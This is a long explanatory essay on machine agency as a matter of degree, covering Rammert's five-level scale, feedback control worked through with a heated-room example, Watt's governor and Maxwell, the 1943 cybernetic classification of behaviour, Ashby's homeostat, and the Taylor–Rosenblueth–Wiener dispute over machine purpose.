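# Machine Agency as a Matter of Degree: Feedback, Self-Activation and Distributed Coordination

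## Machine agency and the five-level scale

Machine agency is the capacity of a machine to act. Engineers, sociologists and philosophers use the term for devices that have little in common. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets too cold. A car with automatic braking slows down without the driver touching the pedal. Warehouse robots divide jobs among themselves and keep out of each other's way, in some designs without a central computer directing each one.

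Each of these machines does something in the world without a person carrying out every step, and what it does depends on what its sensors register. But they look rather different as candidates for agency. The thermostat has one response to one measured quantity. The car starts an action that nobody ordered at that moment. In the fleet, each robot's next move depends on the moves of the others, and it is unclear whether an observer would call the single robot or the whole fleet the agent.

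People disagree about how much a system must be able to do before it has the capacity to act. The question is difficult partly because people credit machines with agency on different grounds. Some think a machine has properties that make it an agent, while others describe it as one only because the description helps them explain or design it. Someone can find the description useful and still deny that the machine has those properties.

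### Two starting points

Philosophers usually start from human action, and on their standard account behaviour is an action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause and explain it. The same movement of an eyelid can be a twitch or a wink, and it is a wink only if the person closed the eye to give a signal. Whether a machine acts then depends on whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions, and most people would say that a thermostat has none. The German sociologist Werner Rammert observes in *Where the action is* (2008) that if only humans have them, talk of acting machines is a metaphor or even a category mistake, but he thinks the inquiry should not stop there. In *Technik und Handeln*, a German essay of 2002, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had already summarised the traditional division as the claim that people act and machines merely function, and challenged both parts of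 it. Against the claim about people, they cite biology on heredity, Freud and Skinner on unconscious drives and reactive behaviour, and sociology on social structures that nobody intended. This evidence shows that a good deal of human behaviour falls short of action on the standard account, but it leaves open whether any machine's behaviour qualifies.

Minimal accounts set a much lower bar. On the weakest of them, anything that produces effects acts. The best-known version in sociology is actor-network theory, associated with Bruno Latour, which describes people and things together as members of networks and calls any of them an "actant". Krummheuer, who analysed video recordings of people dealing with machines, characterises the theory as granting agency to humans and non-humans without distinguishing kinds of agency. Rammert (2002), in *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, traces this to the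 definition of an actant as anything that can correctly serve as the subject of a sentence. "The hammer drives in the nail" is a correct sentence, so the hammer is an actant just as the carpenter is, and the description leaves out the differences between what the two do. Some scholars would not grant artefacts even this much. Brey (2005) illustrates the disagreement with two accounts of the contraceptive pill. In one, the pill brought about sexual liberation. In the other, people who were already in the middle of a revolution gave the pill its meaning and its part in their practices, and the pill by itself had no power.

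On a stricter minimal account, an agent must pursue a goal. The hammer then no longer qualifies as an agent, but the thermostat does if holding a temperature counts as pursuing a goal.

These tests don't help much in comparing the thermostat, the car and the fleet of robots. All three probably fail the standard test, but they all pass the test of producing effects and quite possibly the test of pursuing a goal. Someone who thinks that the fleet has a better claim to agency than the thermostat needs a way to distinguish degrees of agency.

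### Five respects in which machines have changed

Rammert, who taught at the Technical University of Berlin, built such an instrument as part of a larger project. His 2008 paper is mainly about what he calls hybrid constellations, in which people, machines and programs jointly produce an action, such as flying tourists in an Airbus. He wants one vocabulary for the human and technical parts, without claiming that they are the same kind of thing. He also wants to avoid both the fantasy of the machine that throws off human control, for which he cites HAL in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the flat denial that technology has any agency.

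He first asks what has changed in the machines themselves, using five aspects from the engineering literature. The motor aspect concerns movement. Factories went from one stationary steam engine to many electric motors, and automobiles replaced carts and coaches that had to be pulled. The actuator, the part that does the work, developed from hand tools through mechanical machines to automatic systems. The sensor aspect concerns how machines detect their surroundings. Early machines could not do this. Later ones gained feedback, so that a measurement of the current state alters what the machine does next, and then the ability to adapt to changing situations. The processor aspect concerns where the plan of activity is located. In a simple tool, the plan is built into the tool's shape. Punched cards made it exchangeable, and nested computer programs now control the machine's activity. The communicator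 aspect is the newest. Workers at the bench or in the supervisor's office used to watch the machines and report on their condition. Today machines, and even the products they make, transmit their state, location and time by cable or radio tag to people and to one another.

Rammert considers sensing, processing and communicating critical for anything sold as "smart", and he sees the largest step in information processing. He concludes from the changes taken together that the artefacts now deserve to be called agents, though they remain artefacts.

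The sense of "agent" behind this conclusion is fairly modest. Rammert takes it partly from computer science, where a much-cited 1995 text by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings describes software agents by their relative autonomy, reactivity to the environment, pro-activeness and sociability. He also draws on ordinary social life, where a business agent or a spy acts on behalf of a principal, keeping to the principal's general aims but choosing the means. Neither use requires an agent to have aims of its own, so a reader who assumes the philosophical sense of the word will think Rammert claims more than he does.

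### The scale

A machine can be more or less active in each of the five aspects, but these do not give it an overall rank. Rammert ranks machines overall on a five-level scale, which he presents as a first step and as a tool for description and classification.

| Level | What puts a machine on it, according to Rammert | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | All of its movement comes from outside | Hammer; punched card |
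| Semi-active | It acts by itself in one aspect | Record player; machine tool |
| Reactive | A feedback loop adjusts what it does | Adaptive heating system |
| Proactive | It runs self-activating programs | Help agent; car stabilisation |
| Co-operative | It consists of distributed units that coordinate themselves | Smart home; mobile robots |

The thermostat belongs on the reactive level, the self-braking car on the proactive level and the robot fleet on the co-operative level. The "one aspect" in the description of semi-active machines means one of the five aspects. A record player turns its turntable once someone has switched it on, but it cannot detect whether the needle has stuck. A help agent is a program that offers help to a computer user who may not have asked for it.

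Rammert ranks devices by performance rather than by function. A device's function is what it is for, such as slowing a vehicle in the case of a brake. Its performance is what it does while it is working and how it comes to do it. Devices with the same function can stand on quite different levels, so one cannot place "brakes" or "heating" on the scale as a class. One has to know what equipment each system contains and how its parts connect, and Rammert admits that this makes it hard to find typical examples.

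The difficulty appears in his own table, which places car stabilisation on the proactive level. A stabilisation system compares the car's movement with the driver's steering and corrects the difference. This is a feedback loop, the defining feature of the level below. People who agree on how the system works could still disagree about whether it belongs on the higher level, depending on how much weight they give to the fact that it activates without a command.

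### One brake on five levels

Rammert uses the brake as his example. In its simplest form, it is a passive mechanical tool. Someone pulls a lever to press it against the wheel, so all the movement comes from outside. If a small motor activates the brake, it becomes what he calls a semi-active hydraulic machine. A person still decides when to brake but no longer supplies the force.

A brake becomes reactive when an engineer connects it to a measuring instrument with feedback, so that how hard it presses depends on what the instrument registered a moment before. The brakes of the ICE and the TGV, the German and French high-speed trains, rank higher on the scale. They are proactive because they monitor conditions inside and outside the system, compute the critical values and then start to brake by themselves. If the brake systems at the different wheels also communicate, Rammert calls the whole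 system distributed and co-operative.

The example illustrates ranking by performance well because the brake's function stays the same at every level. However, the step to the co-operative level differs from the earlier ones. The motor, the measuring instrument and the self-starting program each add something to a single brake, while communication between the wheels links several brakes. The object ranked at the co-operative level is therefore a group of brakes rather than a single, more capable brake.

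The move from reactive to proactive also requires distinguishing machines that modify a command from machines that act without one. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe an "intelligent" car brake in which the pressure on the pedal no longer goes straight to the wheels. Within hundredths of a second, the on-board computer determines the car's speed and weight and the friction at all four wheels, and changes the driver's command so that the car does not skid on ice. The driver loses some control, but the computer is still modifying a command. A passenger might not notice the difference between this brake and the train brake, but only the train brake clearly fits the description "self-activating", because it starts without a command.

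### Earlier and later versions

Rammert developed this list over several years. His 2002 working paper has no five-step scale. It contrasts machines that merely operate with machines that can select among several possible actions, such as service robots that plan their own route and change it when an obstacle appears. In *Technik in Aktion*, Rammert (2003) proposed a scale of activity with the levels passive, active, reactive, interactive and transactive. The scale rested on four aspects, which did not yet include communication, and he illustrated it with drilling. A hand drill is passive. A power drill is active because it turns by itself at the press of a button. A drill is reactive if its sensors register a harder layer of concrete and it then switches itself to hammer action. An interactive drilling system would look for its own way through the rock for a tunnel, within a corridor fixed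 by its programmers, with constant exchange between its subsystems and with its surroundings.

Rammert gave no drill as an example of the transactive level, which he reserved for systems that reflect on the relation between their goals and their means and change it on their own. The only examples he knew were human teams. By 2008 this level had disappeared. Coordination among machines moved from fourth place to the top, with self-activation just below it. A machine at the highest level of the later table coordinates with others but need not question what it is doing or why, as a system at the top of the older scale would have had to. Without the earlier version, a reader could easily mistake "co-operative" at the top of the table for something close to human agency.

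Rammert has kept to the general approach since. In *Doing Things with Words and Things* (2024), he recommends that researchers understand and design new technologies as constellations of agencies distributed between people, machines and programs. His book *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, published by Springer in August 2025, sets out the programme and includes case studies on air traffic control, autonomous driving, video surveillance and expert systems.

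### Where talk of agency begins to be useful

Rammert writes that on the first two levels of the five-level scale, "or even three", talking about agency brings no new insights, although the scale suggests that even a hammer has a little of it. He considers the mechanical vocabulary of operation and determined movement completely sufficient for these levels. The 2002 paper gives the examples of the bell pull and the bell, the tension of the spring and the clockwork, and the accelerator pedal and the acceleration. The parts mesh so tightly, or the wiring between them is so fixed, that it would be absurd to say that they interact or cooperate.

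He then says that for the vocabulary of agency to make sense, the parts of a system must be able to behave in more than one pre-fixed way, and interaction with other parts or with the environment must change their behaviour. Some parts must also actively search for new information to select their behaviour, and even to change the frame of action given to them in advance.

Rammert concedes in the working papers that software agents remain algorithms. A critic will object that their movements are therefore as determined as those of clockwork. Rammert answers that programmers nest these algorithms and link them in open ways, so events no longer follow one fixed sequence, and describing them as determined operations becomes inadequate. His example is football-playing robots that pass the ball back and forth instead of charging at the goal alone. This is a reasonable answer to how such robots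 should be described, but it does not address whether they are free to do otherwise in any sense that clockwork is not.

The restriction fits Rammert's pragmatism, which judges a concept by the consequences of using it. One consequence here is for how sociologists study technology. When a technical system has low levels of agency and its parts are tightly coupled, he says, a sociologist can treat it as a black box. When the parts are more active and loosely coupled, the sociologist has to follow the system's internal activities to understand what happens when people start to use it. The user's position changes as well. A person with a hammer relies on a fixed function and meets resistance only if the tool is broken or the person is incompetent. A person who uses a programmable machine must instruct it first. A person who works with a program that builds a model of its user and chooses among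 several responses has to deal with results that nobody entered as a command.

These points concern only whether it is useful to describe machines as agents. A defender of the standard account could agree that it is useful for robot fleets and still maintain that nothing in the fleet acts. Elsewhere in the paper, Rammert makes a stronger claim, that advanced technologies take part in human action "with real effects, not only metaphorically". But a hammer also has real effects. If the fleet actually has more agency than a hammer, and isn't just more usefully described as having it, something other than its effects must explain the difference. In a separate model of causality, contingency and intentionality, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer try to identify what that could be.

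The conditions also don't fit the levels exactly. Rammert joins them with "and" and adds "then and only then", so they look like joint requirements. Yet his own example of a proactive system is a train brake that starts by itself when its computed values become critical, and it does not obviously search for new information or change its frame of action. If it were enough that the environment changes the behaviour, the adaptive heating system would qualify, though it is only two levels above the hammer and one below where he seems to want the line. In 2003 he had drawn the line "at the latest" at the interactive level, directly above the reactive one. Each version leaves open whether a reactive machine's feedback loop is just one more mechanism with determined movements or already something else.

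## How feedback loops make a machine reactive

### A heated room with and without feedback

A simple calculation can help show whether a feedback loop is just one more mechanism. Suppose a room loses 0.1 kilowatts (kW) of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, and an engineer installs a heater that always gives off 2 kW. The temperature stops changing when the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, which happens when the room is 20 degrees warmer than the outside. If it is 0° outside, the room settles at 20°, as the engineer intended. If it is −10° outside, the room settles at only 10°, because the heater still gives off 2 kW.

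Engineers call this open-loop control. A control textbook from Pearson defines an open-loop controller as one that uses no measurement of the quantity it controls. It may measure other things. The engineer could put a thermometer outside the house and make the heater give off 0.1 kW for every degree the outside air is below 20°. The heater would then give off 3 kW at −10° and keep the room at 20°. But if someone opened a window and doubled the rate of heat loss, the room would fall to 5° and the heater would not respond, because the room's temperature does not affect it.

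To close the loop, the engineer moves the thermometer indoors. The controller now has a set point of 20° and makes the heater's power proportional to the error, which is the gap between the set point and the room temperature T. The heater gives off K(20 − T) kW, where K, the gain, is the number of kilowatts per degree of error. In a draft textbook on control, Åström and Murray (2006) describe a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other. Here the heater changes the room temperature, which the controller uses to adjust the heater's power.

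The room settles when the heat supplied equals the heat lost. If T_out is the outside temperature, this means

K(20 − T) = 0.1(T − T_out)

and solving for T gives

T = (K·20 + 0.1·T_out)/(K + 0.1)

The room temperature is therefore a weighted average of the set point and the outside temperature, with K and 0.1 as the weights. If K is 1.9, the set point has nineteen times the weight of the outside temperature. The room settles at 19° when it is 0° outside and at 18.5° when it is −10°.

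| Heater | 0° outside | −10° outside | −10° outside, window open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 kW | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| Follows an outdoor thermometer | 20° | 20° | 5° |
| Feedback with K = 1.9 | 19° | 18.5° | 17.1° |

With feedback, a drop of ten degrees outside cools the room by half a degree instead of ten. The open window cools it by only another 1.4 degrees, although the controller has no information about the window and nobody designed it to handle one. A controller that relies on the outdoor thermometer keeps the temperature steadier than feedback does if the engineer's figure for the heat loss is right, but does much worse if that figure is wrong. The feedback controller doesn't need the figure because it responds to the gap between the room's actual and target temperatures, whatever caused it.

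However, on the mild day the fixed heater holds exactly 20° and the feedback controller does not. The remaining error is 0.1(20 − T_out)/(K + 0.1), which is one degree at 0° outside and one and a half at −10°. It remains because the controller supplies heat only when the room is too cold. At exactly 20° it would supply none, and the room would cool. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois make the same point about an electric motor: under proportional control, a large gain brings the speed close to its target, but some error always remains. Nor would the error be smaller in a room that warmed up faster but lost heat at the same rate. An online course, Dynamics and Control's *First-order system with proportional control*, derives an error of 1/(K + 1) for a standard system and notes that it does not depend on how quickly the system responds. (The K in that formula is the gain relative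 to the losses, which is 1.9/0.1 = 19 for the room, so the error is a twentieth of the 20 degrees between the outside air and the set point.)

Engineers can remove the error by making the controller respond to past error as well as current error. They call this integral action, because the controller adds up the error over time. The controller keeps raising the power while the room is below 20° and keeps lowering it while the room is above, so it can settle only when the error is zero. Åström and Murray point out that drivers came to know integral action through cruise control, which carmakers introduced in 1958. The car slows when it starts to climb a hill, slowly regains its speed while still climbing, and goes slightly too fast at the top.

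### Correcting too much

In the formula for T, a larger K always means a smaller error. With K = 9.9, the room would settle within 0.3 degrees of the set point even at −10° outside. But the formula only gives the temperature at which the room settles, and the room may never settle if the correction is too strong.

The trouble comes from delay. A radiator takes time to warm up and goes on giving off heat after the controller has switched it off, and the thermometer lags behind the air. By the time a correction takes effect, the measurement that prompted it is out of date. A simple way to include this is to let the controller act in steps. At each step it measures the error e, the number of degrees by which the room is too cold, and then changes the temperature by g times that error before it measures again. What remains is

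e(k+1) = (1 − g)e(k)

where k counts the steps. (This leaves out the heat loss and assumes that the device can cool as well as heat.) Suppose the room starts 8 degrees too cold.

| g | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | Steady decay |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5 | Swings that die out |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27, 40.5 | Swings that grow |

With g = 0.5, the controller removes half the error each time. With g = 1.5, it overshoots, so a room that was 8 degrees too cold becomes 4 degrees too hot, but each swing is half as large as the one before. With g = 2.5, each swing is 1.5 times as large as the one before. The borderline is g = 2, where the room would alternate between 8 degrees too cold and 8 degrees too hot forever.

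In the last row of the table, the controller always corrects in the right direction, cooling a hot room and heating a cold one, but each correction leaves the room further from the set point. A designer who uses negative feedback therefore also has to match the strength of the correction to the delays in the system being controlled. If the engineer connects the controller backwards, so that it cools a cold room, g is negative and the feedback is positive. With g = −0.5, the error grows from 8 to 12, 18 and then 27 without changing sign.

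A household thermostat is cruder than either of these controllers because it only switches the heating on or off. In *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener (1948) warns that a badly designed thermostat can make a house's temperature oscillate violently. According to Åström and Murray, a good thermostat therefore turns the heater off a little before the room reaches the set point.

### Watt's governor

People built feedback devices long before anyone had a theory of them. Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, begins their history with a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic, made in Alexandria in the third century BC. Water flows faster from a full vessel than from a half-empty one, so Ktesibios kept the water level constant with a mechanism much like the float and valve in a modern toilet tank. The governor that James Watt put on his steam engine in 1788 made feedback famous, but millers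 had probably been using governors in windmills since the 1760s, according to the Mills Archive's *Into the Industrial Age*.

Early steam engines sped up when the pressure in the boiler rose or the load became lighter. Watt's governor has two heavy balls that hang on rods on opposite sides of a shaft turned by the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink and the valve opens again. Wiener calls this feedback negative because it tends to oppose what the system is already doing.

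Cziko writes that the engine's speed remained constant as a result. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), was more exact. He separated two kinds of regulator. In the first, which he called moderators, the correction is proportional to the error in speed, and the machine settles at

speed = V + (P − R)/F

where V is the normal speed, P the driving power, R the resistance and F the strength of the correction. If P rises for good, the speed also rises for good, though by less than it would without the regulator. This is the same remaining error as in the heated room. Maxwell put Watt's governor in this class, so the most famous governor in history is not a governor in his sense. He kept that name for regulators that go on increasing the resistance for as long as the machine runs too fast, and so bring it back to exactly the normal speed, as integral action does.

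Maxwell also worked out when a regulator makes matters worse. A disturbance can grow or shrink steadily, or it can turn into swings that grow or shrink, and only the two shrinking kinds are acceptable. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with an adjustable strength of correction. As he turned it up, the machine returned to its normal speed more and more quickly, until the governor suddenly went into what Maxwell calls a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. For this governor, Maxwell's condition for stability amounts to

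Y(F/M + Y/B) > G

Here M is the inertia of the machine and B that of the governor's moving part. F is the force an error in speed exerts on this part, G is the braking its movement produces, and Y is the friction that damps it. If an engineer raises G far enough, the condition fails. Raising Y restores it, and Maxwell's remedy was to do this by hanging a weight from the moving part into a thick liquid.

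A feedback loop is a mechanism with determined movements. The parts of a governor move as predictably as those of a clock, and Maxwell could write down the equations. A governor differs from a clock in how its parts affect each other. In a clock, the influence runs from the spring through the wheels to the hands, and holding back a hand with a finger does not make the spring push harder. In a governed engine, the speed moves the governor's balls, the balls move the valve, and the valve changes the speed. Åström and Murray note that explaining such a system one cause at a time leads to a circular argument, so engineers have to analyse it as a whole.

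A machine does not need anything like a computer to be reactive in Rammert's sense. In Watt's governor, the same pair of balls detects the speed and supplies the movement that corrects it. The cruise control that Chrysler offered in 1958 still contained a centrifugal governor.

### The classification of 1943

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits it with leading Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, which reduces the gap between the current state and the intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea into a general classification of behaviour by grades, some sixty years before Rammert's five levels.

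In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. They look only at what affects the object and what the object does to its surroundings, and deliberately leave out its internal structure. This lets them put machines, animals and people into the same classes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active from passive behaviour. An object behaves actively if it is the source of the energy in its output, even if it stored that energy earlier. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the air carries it.

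Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it moves towards no final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can equally well fire at random. They call machines such as a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful. Their wording, "may be interpreted", leaves open the separate dispute over whether such a machine has a purpose of its own.

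Purposeful behaviour divides next into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that no signal from its eyes could reach its muscles in time to change the movement. Similarly, an engineer can aim a machine at a lamp even if the machine cannot detect light. Both the snake and the machine have a goal, but no signal from it corrects them on the way. A homing torpedo does receive such signals, and they change its course. Rosenblueth and his co-authors use "feedback" only for the negative kind, and they reserve the old philosophical word "teleological" for behaviour that it controls. They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to contradict the example of the snake. They appear to mean that some signal from the goal is necessary at some time, if only before the strike begins.

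Finally, they divide feedback behaviour according to whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it and shows no sign of anticipating where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. This is first-order prediction, since the cat has to foresee only one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, the target's and the stone's, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. A bloodhound on a trail makes no prediction, because smell gives it information about place but not about time. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can make.

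The classification also links the failures of machines with those of people. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots, it receives a stronger signal in the opposite direction, overshoots again by more, and misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, have a similar difficulty. When a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth, and the water spills. The three authors conclude that the cerebellum's main function may be to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance is striking, but it is only an analogy between two patterns of movement, because their method does not examine the mechanisms that produce them.

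"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) divides behaviour in two at each step, then subdivides only one of the two classes. It doesn't distinguish kinds of passive or random behaviour, so its classification is less like a family tree than a ladder that ends in high-order prediction. Both this ladder and Rammert's scale have a passive class at the bottom and feedback in the middle, but their upper parts have little in common. Rammert's next steps depend on whether a machine starts without a command and whether several units coordinate. The 1943 ladder uses neither criterion and ranks machines by how far ahead they predict. A plain thermostat and one that switches the heater off early are both reactive on Rammert's scale, but the second arguably belongs in the 1943 predictive class and the first does not.

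Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew that other orderings were possible. They write that each of their dichotomies "singles out arbitrarily one feature" and leaves a shapeless remainder, and that their criteria are of different kinds. One could just as well divide behaviour into continuous and discontinuous, or by whether the output is proportional to the input. They chose their divisions because these draw attention to prediction and purpose and apply equally to machines and living things. These are good reasons to use the classification in research, but they do not show that something higher in it has more agency, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow never claim that it does.

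### A loop that changes another loop

In all the machines described so far, the loop stays the same. The engineer chooses the gain and the direction of the correction, and if either is wrong, the machine keeps making the same error. In the late 1940s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could change its own settings when they failed.

The homeostat consists of four electrical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. It regulates the angle of each magnet, which should stay near a central position. Each unit sends out a current that grows as its magnet moves away from the centre, and the currents from the other three units push that magnet to one side or the other. Moving one magnet therefore moves the others, and their movements act back on the first. Depending on the strength and direction of the currents, the magnets either return to the centre after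 a push or swing further and further out.

A second loop changes these strengths and directions. When a magnet swings out to about 45°, a relay closes and a switch in that unit moves to its next position, where the incoming current has a different strength or direction. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A switch keeps moving as long as its magnet stays too far out. Once a combination brings the magnets back to the centre, the switches stay where they are.

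Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. He had living things in mind, and he used the term "essential variables" for the quantities, such as blood pressure, that an animal must keep within limits to survive. In lecture slides on ultrastability, Di Paolo (2006) describes a "double feedback". The first loop runs between the organism and its surroundings through perception and movement. The second runs through the essential variables. If these go out of bounds, they change the parameters that govern behaviour. The organism has adapted if the whole system then finds a new equilibrium.

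One can add a second loop to the heated room in the same way. Suppose that an electrician has connected the controller backwards, with g = −0.5, and that a second device picks a new value of g at random whenever the error exceeds 15 degrees in either direction. The error grows from 8 to 12 and then to 18, so the device picks a new value. If it picks 2.5, the next error is −27 and it has to pick again. If it then picks 0.5, the error shrinks to −13.5, −6.75 and so on, and g stays at 0.5. The device found this value by trying values at random until the error stayed within the limits, without calculating which one was right.

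In one of Ashby's tests of the homeostat, a single unit was connected back to itself, and the operator reversed a connection so that the current pushed the magnet outwards. The magnet kept moving outwards until the switch moved once to a new setting, which happened to bring the magnet back. After another reversal, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In a later test with three units, the operator joined two of the magnets with a thin glass fibre so that they could move only together, a complication that Ashby had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable and then found settings that restored its stability. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, which showed that the new settings depended on the fibre.

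Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it increases every roll and keeps doing so to the end. An ultrastable pilot would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its settings until it levelled the plane. A fixed loop can correct only disturbances to the quantity it regulates, whereas the second loop, which changes the settings, can also correct faults in the first, including faults the designer did not foresee.

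However, the homeostat does not use a failed attempt to choose a better one. If one combination in a hundred is stable, a random search takes about a hundred attempts on average, and the aeroplane may not survive that many. Ashby recognised part of this problem in animals, and required that the settings start to change well before an essential variable reaches a lethal level.

Ashby argued that whether a determined machine such as the homeostat can change its behavior of its own accord depends on what the observer can see. Someone who sees only the magnets finds that they respond to a push one way today and another way tomorrow. Nothing about the magnets explains the difference, so the change seems spontaneous. Someone who can also see the switches finds that each state of the machine follows from the one before. On this view, a machine can be completely determined and still appear spontaneous,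 and that appearance is weak evidence that it has more agency than a thermostat.

The homeostat can change how it brings the magnets back to the centre, but not where the centre is or how far out a magnet may swing before the switch moves. Ashby fixed both when he built it, just as the engineer fixed the 20° for the room. Froese, in *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, accepts a reading of the homeostat as a model of life governed from outside, and objects that living beings are actively goal-directed. *Interpreting Ashby* replies that this reading comes from the second edition of Ashby's main book, and that the first edition allows the opposite reading, on which his theory is compatible with the autonomy of living things. It also warns against treating the homeostat as Ashby's last word on the subject. The two papers disagree about Ashby's theory of organisms, but on either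 reading somebody else set the machine's goal.

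## Whether feedback gives a machine a purpose of its own

Once a thermostat or a homeostat is running, it can reach its target without further help from the person who set it. Someone could say that the thermostat now has the purpose of keeping the room at 20°. Someone else could say that only the people in the house have this purpose, and that the thermostat, like a blanket, is their means of achieving it.

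Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow said that machines guided by feedback have purposes. Philosophers have objected on several grounds, some much better than others.

### The cybernetic argument

The case for calling a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" comes down to a short argument:

1. Behaviour is purposeful if it is directed to a goal, or final condition.
2. In a machine with negative feedback, the distance from such a condition controls the behaviour.
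3. Behaviour that this distance controls is directed to that condition.
4. Therefore, a machine with negative feedback behaves purposefully.

The present gap between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship turns its rudder, so the argument does not require the future to influence the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore saw no conflict between determinism and teleology in their restricted sense. They wanted to make purpose a respectable concept again. Talk of purposes had a bad name in science because a goal lies in the future and so cannot cause the movements that lead to it, and behaviourist psychologists of the time, as *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recalls, treated purpose as a dirty word.

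However, "intrinsically" is ambiguous. It can mean that moving towards the goal is part of how the machine works, as it is for a homing torpedo but not for a gun that somebody has to aim. It can also mean that the goal is the machine's own and not just its owner's. The argument supports the claim only in the first sense, because none of its steps concerns whose goal it is.

The 1943 paper also treats human purposes differently from those of machines. It bases the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the movements follow without any choice of which muscles to contract. An experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain can trigger a movement but not a purpose. Rosenblueth and his co-authors therefore call the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact rather than an arbitrary interpretation. Yet under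 their definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A torpedo can meet this definition with nothing inside it that corresponds to the drinker's decision. To show that the torpedo has a purpose in the same sense as the drinker, they would have to show that the decision is itself a feedback process, but their evidence concerns how people control a movement once they have decided to make it.

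### Taylor's objections and the car that follows a man

The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science printed a criticism by Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, together with a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder by Taylor.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) argues that the definitions are far too broad. If behaviour is any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, then a perfectly still object behaves whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal has a similar weakness, because it requires the object to reach a definite "correlation" with something else and the 1943 paper never explains that word. Two things are ordinarily correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and anything that comes to rest stands in some relation to something. A stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence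 would then have reached its goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They answered with an example that Cziko later put at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. They evidently thought it would make none. Either car turns when the man turns, so someone who recorded only its path could not tell whether a human was driving.

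The example does distinguish the car from the stone. If the man jumps to the left, the car steers left, whereas moving the fence would not change the stone's path down the hill. Feedback therefore lets us test for a goal by moving the supposed goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. A homing torpedo passes this test, while a clock, a roulette wheel and a rolling stone fail it.

But the test does not show the exact goal. A driver who only wants to frighten the man would steer the same course until he braked at the last moment. The driver knows which of these he intends without watching where the car goes. Taylor noted in his rejoinder that people do not learn their own purposes by observing their behaviour. He also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run may end with a hit, an explosion and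 wreckage on the seabed, and we call the hit its goal partly because we know why navies build torpedoes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener had also complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose. He admitted this was fair and supplied one. On his view, behaviour is purposive if the agent desires something and believes the behaviour will help bring it about. He did not require the agent to be conscious of the desire or the belief. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

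This account seems to exclude the thermostat, but the broad sense of "belief" creates a difficulty for Taylor. The man presumably counts as believing his chair would hold him because he sat down as if he expected it to. A thermostat likewise turns on the heating as if it wanted a warm room and expected the radiator to provide one. Daniel Dennett later made this way of describing systems into a general method. Taylor needs a reason other than their behavior to count tacit beliefs in the man but not in the thermostat.

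Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Taylor and later critics mainly attacked the method of ignoring what is inside the object and the choice of the word "teleological". Both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively.

### What Perry had said in 1917

Taylor remarked in a footnote that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis more than thirty years earlier, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry critically examines the thesis and accepts only some of it.

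Perry first distinguishes a tendency towards equilibrium from a tendency to maintain it. A moving body slows down and stops, and a clock runs down, but neither does anything to get back to rest if someone sets it going again. When a gust of wind bends a candle flame, the flame recovers its shape afterwards but does nothing to counteract the gust. A self-winding clock is different because an extra mechanism restores the tension of its spring. Perry counts the governor and the thermostat as cases of maintenance too. He considers their human design "accidental" to them, since the same mechanism might have arisen in nature and would work the same way.

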